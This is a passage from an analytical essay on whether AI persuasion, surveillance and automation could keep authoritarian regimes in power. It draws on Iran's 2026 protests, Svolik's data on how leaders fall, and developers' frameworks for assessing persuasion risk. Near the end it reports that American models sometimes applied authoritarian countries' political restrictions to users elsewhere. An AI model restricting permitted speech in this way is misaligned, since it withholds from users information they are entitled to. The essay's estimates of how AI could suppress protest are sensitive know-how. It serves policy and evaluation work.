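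The cases where the authorities did intercept people suggest that targeting works best against small, identifiable groups, such as known petitioners in Sichuan or the organised opposition in East Germany. Targeting did not prevent larger crowds from gathering later in Zhengzhou and Leipzig. None of these cases shows how many people would have protested without the intervention.

The historical record also overrepresents revolutions that happened, because protests that the police prevented may leave no trace. But the absence of a protest doesn't prove that the police prevented one, since it can also be due to chance. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot were evenly spread. Just over half of those crowds would have no rioters or only one, by chance alone.

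How a regime stops the starters can matter as much as whether it finds them. Arrests can make other people angry enough to go first, and they can be diplomatically embarrassing, as East Germany found. Jennifer Pan wondered in the interview with Truex whether tailoring would make demobilisation even less visible than it already is. A friendly conversation that kept a student at home would not create a martyr. In the 20-person town, if publicly arresting both starters lowered everyone else's threshold by 1, the other 18 would protest, whereas quietly persuading them would keep everyone at home.

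## The capabilities that would change a regime's stability

Keeping protesters at home protects a dictator only against protesters, and most dictators who were forced out lost power to people on their own side. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and constitutional processes such as elections. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

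| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders included politicians as well as soldiers. In the Soviet Union, for example, Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The pattern held when Svolik left out leaders who lasted less than a year.

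Uprisings have since become more important. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent in the decade before 2012. The share who fell amid a revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. These are shares of all exits, including deaths in office and election defeats, so they are not comparable with Svolik's 68 per cent. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a later dataset in which coups still account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

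A coup often changes the ruler and leaves the regime in place, as in the Soviet case. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 per cent of successful revolts but only 10 per cent of successful coups. Controlling the public therefore does more to protect the regime than controlling insiders, which mainly protects the ruler.

Insiders can also decide whether an uprising succeeds. Ceauşescu fell in 1989 after the Romanian army refused to keep using force against the crowds, and the East German security forces let the marchers in Leipzig pass. This fits Kuran's point that an officer can matter more than a civilian, so a regime may depend more on its officers' loyalty than on public opinion.

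### What kept the Iranian government in power

Iran's rulers faced one of the largest recent tests of this kind. After the protests of 2022, they installed street cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept defying the rules, and the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026.

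The protests in Iran began on 28 December 2025, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. CircleID reports that some participants received text messages saying the authorities had recorded their "presence at illegal gatherings" and that intelligence services were watching them. The protests still grew. Amnesty International's *Right to Protest* describes massacres by the authorities, mainly on 8 and 9 January, and calls January 2026 the deadliest period of repression in decades of its research on Iran.

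The death toll is disputed. According to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*, the government counted 3,117 deaths and said most were security personnel or bystanders. Iran International, a television channel based abroad, reported more than 36,500 deaths on the two worst days, a figure nobody could immediately verify. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, 5,858 of them protesters, and was investigating another 17,091. In September a UN mission concluded that the killings had happened "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

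Surveillance was more useful to the government afterwards. CircleID reports that officials used phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted online activity to list suspected protesters. The Lowy Institute adds that a government can use network monitoring tools to reconstruct protest networks after an internet blackout and make arrests long after a demonstration ends. The news agency cited in the bulletin had recorded 42,324 arrests by 28 January. *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest* (Hafezi, 2026) reports that the arrests were meant to deter further protests.

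Surveillance may still deter protest, despite this case. The government had bought the cameras to enforce a dress code, and nobody knows how many more people would have protested without them. But when the protests became large, the government relied on armed people who were willing to shoot.

Persuasion would have needed an enormous effect to replace that violence. Suppose three million people were ready to march and the security forces could contain 300,000 without shooting. Persuasion would then have to keep nine out of ten at home. The most effective chatbot strategy in the petition experiments raised the share of people who signed by about 24 percentage points. If a chatbot could keep 24 per cent of the marchers at home, about 2.3 million would still turn out. Acting before the crowds formed would be easier, since stopping a few early protesters can prevent a cascade, but the regime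 would have to find those protesters in time.

### Six capabilities and how to test them

The cases and experiments suggest six capabilities that could make a regime harder to remove. The cut-offs in this table are judgement calls, and the last column is based on public evidence, so a secret system could have done better.

| Capability | Test | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden belief | Among people afraid to speak, at least half of those the model places in the most hostile tenth belong there | No |
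| Quiet interventions that can tolerate errors | Approaching everyone the model flags reduces the total number who protest, counting those it angers | Cheap enough, but the effect is unknown |
| Lasting effects on costly behaviour | Six months later, people still act differently at some cost to themselves, even if their own experience contradicts the message | No |
| Reaching people who avoid politics | Among a random sample who are unpaid and free to ignore it, a message has at least half its effect in a paid experiment | No for arguments, yes for orders and warnings |
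| Controlling insiders, or doing without them | A system exposes most of the planted plotters in an exercise, or a force can clear a city after half its members refuse to take part | No |
| Checking the model | Accuracy measured in calm times holds up in a crisis | No |

**Reading hidden belief.** If hostility to the regime and a model's scores both follow a bell curve, the two must have a correlation of about 0.74 for half the people the model flags to be hostile. The best simulations of individuals reached 0.64 on survey questions, with volunteers who had little reason to lie. A fair test would need evidence of what frightened people really thought. Researchers could run a model on letters and files from a fallen dictatorship, then compare its results with what the same people told interviewers once it was safe. People may misremember their old opinions or make them sound better than they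 were, but this would still be a better test than any so far.

**Quiet interventions that can tolerate errors.** An automated message costs almost nothing, so the main risk is that it angers people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Suppose only the most hostile tenth of a city intends to protest. With a correlation of 0.2, only 17 of every 100 people flagged are in that tenth. If a message keeps one in ten of those 17 at home, the protest loses 1.7 people, but it gains more than that if the message provokes just over 2 per cent of the other 83 into joining. With a correlation of 0.6, the message could provoke up to about 6 per cent of the people wrongly flagged before it made the protest larger.

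Governments can already send personal warnings to protesters, as Iran did by text message, and restrict people's movement automatically, as Zhengzhou did with red health codes. In both cases, no one measured how many people stayed away and how many became angrier. A friendly message might provoke fewer people than a threat, but it might also deter fewer.

**Lasting effects on behaviour that requires sacrifice.** Chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions within minutes, but signing required very little of them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use barely changed opinions. Neither result shows whether a chatbot could make someone give up a day's pay or stay away from a protest they had wanted to join.

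The message would also have to compete with what people can see for themselves. Romanians had lived through nearly a decade of severe shortages of essential goods before the riots of December 1989. A chatbot might have persuaded some of them to blame foreigners for the shortages, but it could hardly have persuaded them that there were no shortages. Tests of persuasion on issues that people know only from the news may therefore overstate how well it would work against a grievance they experience firsthand.

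**Reaching people who avoid politics.** These people matter because large protests draw in many who have never been active. They also leave less political data for a model to learn from. Few American voters replied when a campaign's chatbot texted them, and an assistant that waits for political topics to come up seldom gets to make an argument. A government can make everybody read a warning or scan a code, but that doesn't make them think about an argument.

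### Controlling the people who carry out orders

Insiders are easier to monitor than a whole population because there are fewer of them. Suppose that five of a country's 1,000 senior officers are plotting a coup, and that a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of loyal officers. It would flag about 15 people, five of them real plotters. The ruler's trusted staff could investigate all 15, although the ten innocent officers might become less loyal if they found out. If the same system scanned a million citizens, of whom one in 10,000 was a threat, only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct.

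It is unclear whether any system could reach 99 per cent accuracy. Coups are rare, and plotters know that the ruler is watching and may understand the methods used. A test with volunteers posing as plotters would tend to overstate the system's accuracy, because the volunteers would not be risking their lives or careers and might be less careful.

Monitoring could shift power from a dictator's allies to the dictator even if it caught few plotters. Svolik argues that the allies can stop him taking more power only by threatening to remove him. A little uncertainty about whether they would succeed weakens that threat. If the allies suspect that software is reading their messages, they may be too afraid to approach one another. The dictator can then take power from them step by step until nobody is strong enough to stop him. Svolik calls the result established autocracy, and finds that such rulers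 usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their allies. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

But the dictator would depend on whoever ran the monitoring system. A security chief who controlled it could hide a plot or invent evidence against rivals. Svolik also argues that regular meetings and formal rules stabilise regimes by letting the dictator's allies see whether the dictator is keeping to agreements. Software that let the dictator watch the allies without letting them watch the dictator would not reassure them in this way, and some might decide to move against the dictator early.

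A regime could instead try to rely on fewer people. Amodei expects machines to carry out orders that humans would refuse, which is the part of his argument that has least to do with persuasion. Rulers have older ways of reducing the risk of refusal. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that Iran used foreign Shia militias as well as its own forces, and foreigners may be more willing to fire on a crowd. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz contrast Syria's largely clan-based and highly loyal security services with the more professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia, which some scholars think resisted calls for a brutal crackdown.

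A useful measure of automation's effect is how many people can refuse orders before an operation fails. If clearing a capital's streets normally takes 10,000 people and fails once 3,000 refuse, automation has changed little until the operation can withstand far more than 3,000 refusals. No government is known to have cleared a large city mainly with machines. Even the surveillance campaign in Xinjiang depended on huge numbers of officials.

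### How censorship weakens the censor's own AI

A regime that uses a model also has to know when the model has stopped working. Eddie Yang's research on what he calls the authoritarian data problem is the best evidence that this is difficult. As Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model used by a Chinese social media company. He then used simulations to study how censorship affects a system trained on such posts.

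Yang found that the model loses accuracy under repression. The loss is worst in a political crisis, because people suddenly write what they had been keeping to themselves and the training data contains little like it.

Crises also multiply the number of forbidden posts. Suppose a system catches 90 per cent of 1,000 forbidden posts on a normal day and misses 100. If a crisis brings 100,000 and the system catches only 70 per cent of them, it misses 30,000. A regime that had tested the system only in calm periods would have expected it to miss 10,000.

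In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), more posts from the same censored network barely improved Yang's model, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang takes this to imply that open societies may unintentionally help authoritarian governments censor their citizens.

Foreign data has limits, however. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that the coded language on Weibo often differs from political discussion on Western platforms, and that foreign workers may not understand it well enough to label it. Chinese companies therefore still have human reviewers make the final decision on ambiguous posts. When a language model is trained on text from around the world, that text probably includes a good deal of uncensored Chinese, so the problem may be less severe than it was for the model Yang studied.

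Yang's result applies most directly to systems that learn from what people choose to say. Even these systems can be useful to a regime despite their mistakes. *How Automated Censorship Works in China* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) found a notable gap between automated and human censorship decisions, but concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A regime could therefore have detailed files on its citizens without being able to tell how accurate its guesses about their loyalty were.

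A regime could find out more by relaxing repression in a few places and checking the model against what people said there. But it would give up some control, and people who suspected a test would still speak carefully.

### Which capabilities matter alone

Replacing the people who carry out orders with machines would affect a regime's stability more than any other single capability. A ruler whose machines could disperse protests and guard the palace would not need to know what citizens thought or change their minds. Reliable monitoring of insiders would also affect stability on its own, although it would protect the ruler more than the regime.

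The capabilities aimed at the public depend much more on one another. Suppose that a regime tries to stop the most hostile tenth of adults from protesting. Its model finds 39 per cent of them, its message reaches 60 per cent of those it finds, and the message works on 20 per cent of the people it reaches. The share it keeps at home is

0.39 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.047, or about 5 per cent.

These figures are generous. They come from the best simulations of survey answers, from the eight-week experiment after its designers had encouraged economic topics, and from petition signing. If the model identified every hostile person, the share would rise to 12 per cent. If the message worked on everyone it reached, the share would be only 23 per cent, because the model would still miss most hostile people.

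Sending the same message to the whole population would also keep 12 per cent of the hostile people at home, and the regime would not need to know what anyone believes. Modelling each citizen is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the message more effective, saves money or avoids provoking people who were never going to protest. Because automated messages are cheap, avoiding provocation may be the strongest of these reasons.

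A message that had a large, lasting effect on behaviour that involves effort or personal risk would therefore make reading beliefs much less important, if the regime could get people to pay attention to it. Reading hidden beliefs has some value without persuasion because police can arrest the people it identifies, as they seem to have done in the Chinese counties with new street cameras. To act against a whole discontented population, though, the regime would also need interventions mild enough that it could tolerate using them on thousands of people by mistake. Checking the model doesn't directly control anyone, but the regime needs to do it to know whether its other tools still work after people adapt.

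### Evasion and citizens' own tools

Citizens adapt to surveillance in ways that take little money or effort. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras in 2019, although *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) cites reports that the police still arrested people with the help of AI identification. Protests over land seizures and unpaid wages continue in China despite heavy surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. China's movement against covid lockdowns grew for months before the demonstrations with blank sheets of paper.

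Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance works partly by bluff. People censor themselves because they might be watched, so a government gains from exaggerating what its systems can do. People become less afraid when they see the systems fail, so Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend publicising failures. This works only if the systems really are poor. In Iran, telling people that cameras could not identify them would have been dangerous, given the arrests that followed.

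AI also gives opponents of a regime new tools. After the disputed Venezuelan election of July 2024, media organisations created two AI newsreaders so that journalists did not have to show their faces. Activists can use software to check their phones for spyware, translate reports and organise evidence of abuses. But Cevallos, who trains activists, says they often need a year or more to get the resources to counter the misuse of a new technology, by which time governments are well ahead. Governments can also pay for development. According to ScienceBlog, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police purchases of facial recognition stimulate further innovation, which can in turn strengthen the regime.

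Chatbots might help citizens in a more ordinary way, by encouraging them to ask questions and notice contradictions. Lukianoff and Thierer endorse the argument that this makes advanced AI hard to contain in a system built on censorship. Chinese developers have contained it fairly well so far by training their chatbots to follow the official line. Foreign models do not always offer a way around this. An Oversight Board report found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere (described in Fortune, 2026).

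Law, a Hong Kong activist living abroad, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect the code words people use inside China. Yang's results suggest a drawback, because plain political discussion on Western platforms also improved the censorship model. Keeping quiet would deprive the censors of data, but it would also keep other citizens from learning that others share their views.

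The cost of control is another possible limit. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12 per cent more than its official military budget, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced that spending. Jennifer Pan told Truex that the same models that help a government sort information also produce far more information to sort. If citizens use AI to write thousands of harmless messages, or to rephrase forbidden ones, AI saves the government less.

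These defences work best against attempts to read beliefs and classify speech. They do much less against someone willing to shoot, and would do little against a machine that followed orders to shoot.

### What developers and regulators look for

AI companies and regulators have their own thresholds for dangerous persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

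Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk covers personalised targeting, long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It mentions high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so of the three documents, the code comes closest to covering attempts to influence a regime's insiders. But signing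 is voluntary, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Tests based on these definitions could detect a model with large, lasting effects on behaviour if they measured behaviour. A test that measured only opinions could miss such a model, because the chatbots that changed attitudes most in the petition experiments did not reliably produce the most signatures. A test with paid volunteers would also give little idea of how many people a message could reach in ordinary life.

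OpenAI's original top level would have been too high to detect capabilities that matter for a regime's stability. A message that worked on one potential protester in ten would fall far short of the ability to convince almost anyone, but it could shrink a protest if it cost almost nothing to send and provoked few others. DeepMind's level could in principle cover such a message because it refers to the scale of the harm, but an evaluator would have to consider the cost of sending the message and the government's ability to reach people, as well as the size of the effect.

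Persuasion tests would not measure most of the other capabilities in the table. These include inferring people's hidden beliefs from their private messages and replacing soldiers with machines, neither of which requires persuading anyone. Whether a regime can check its model depends on the regime's own data and on how frightened its citizens are, so a developer could not measure this before release.

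Investigations of misuse can detect some of what these tests miss. OpenAI learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" because a user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on them, and no test of the model's persuasiveness would have revealed the operators or their targets. But a company can investigate only the people who use its service. A government that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave the company no such records, and the European code would not require its signatories to look for misuse there.
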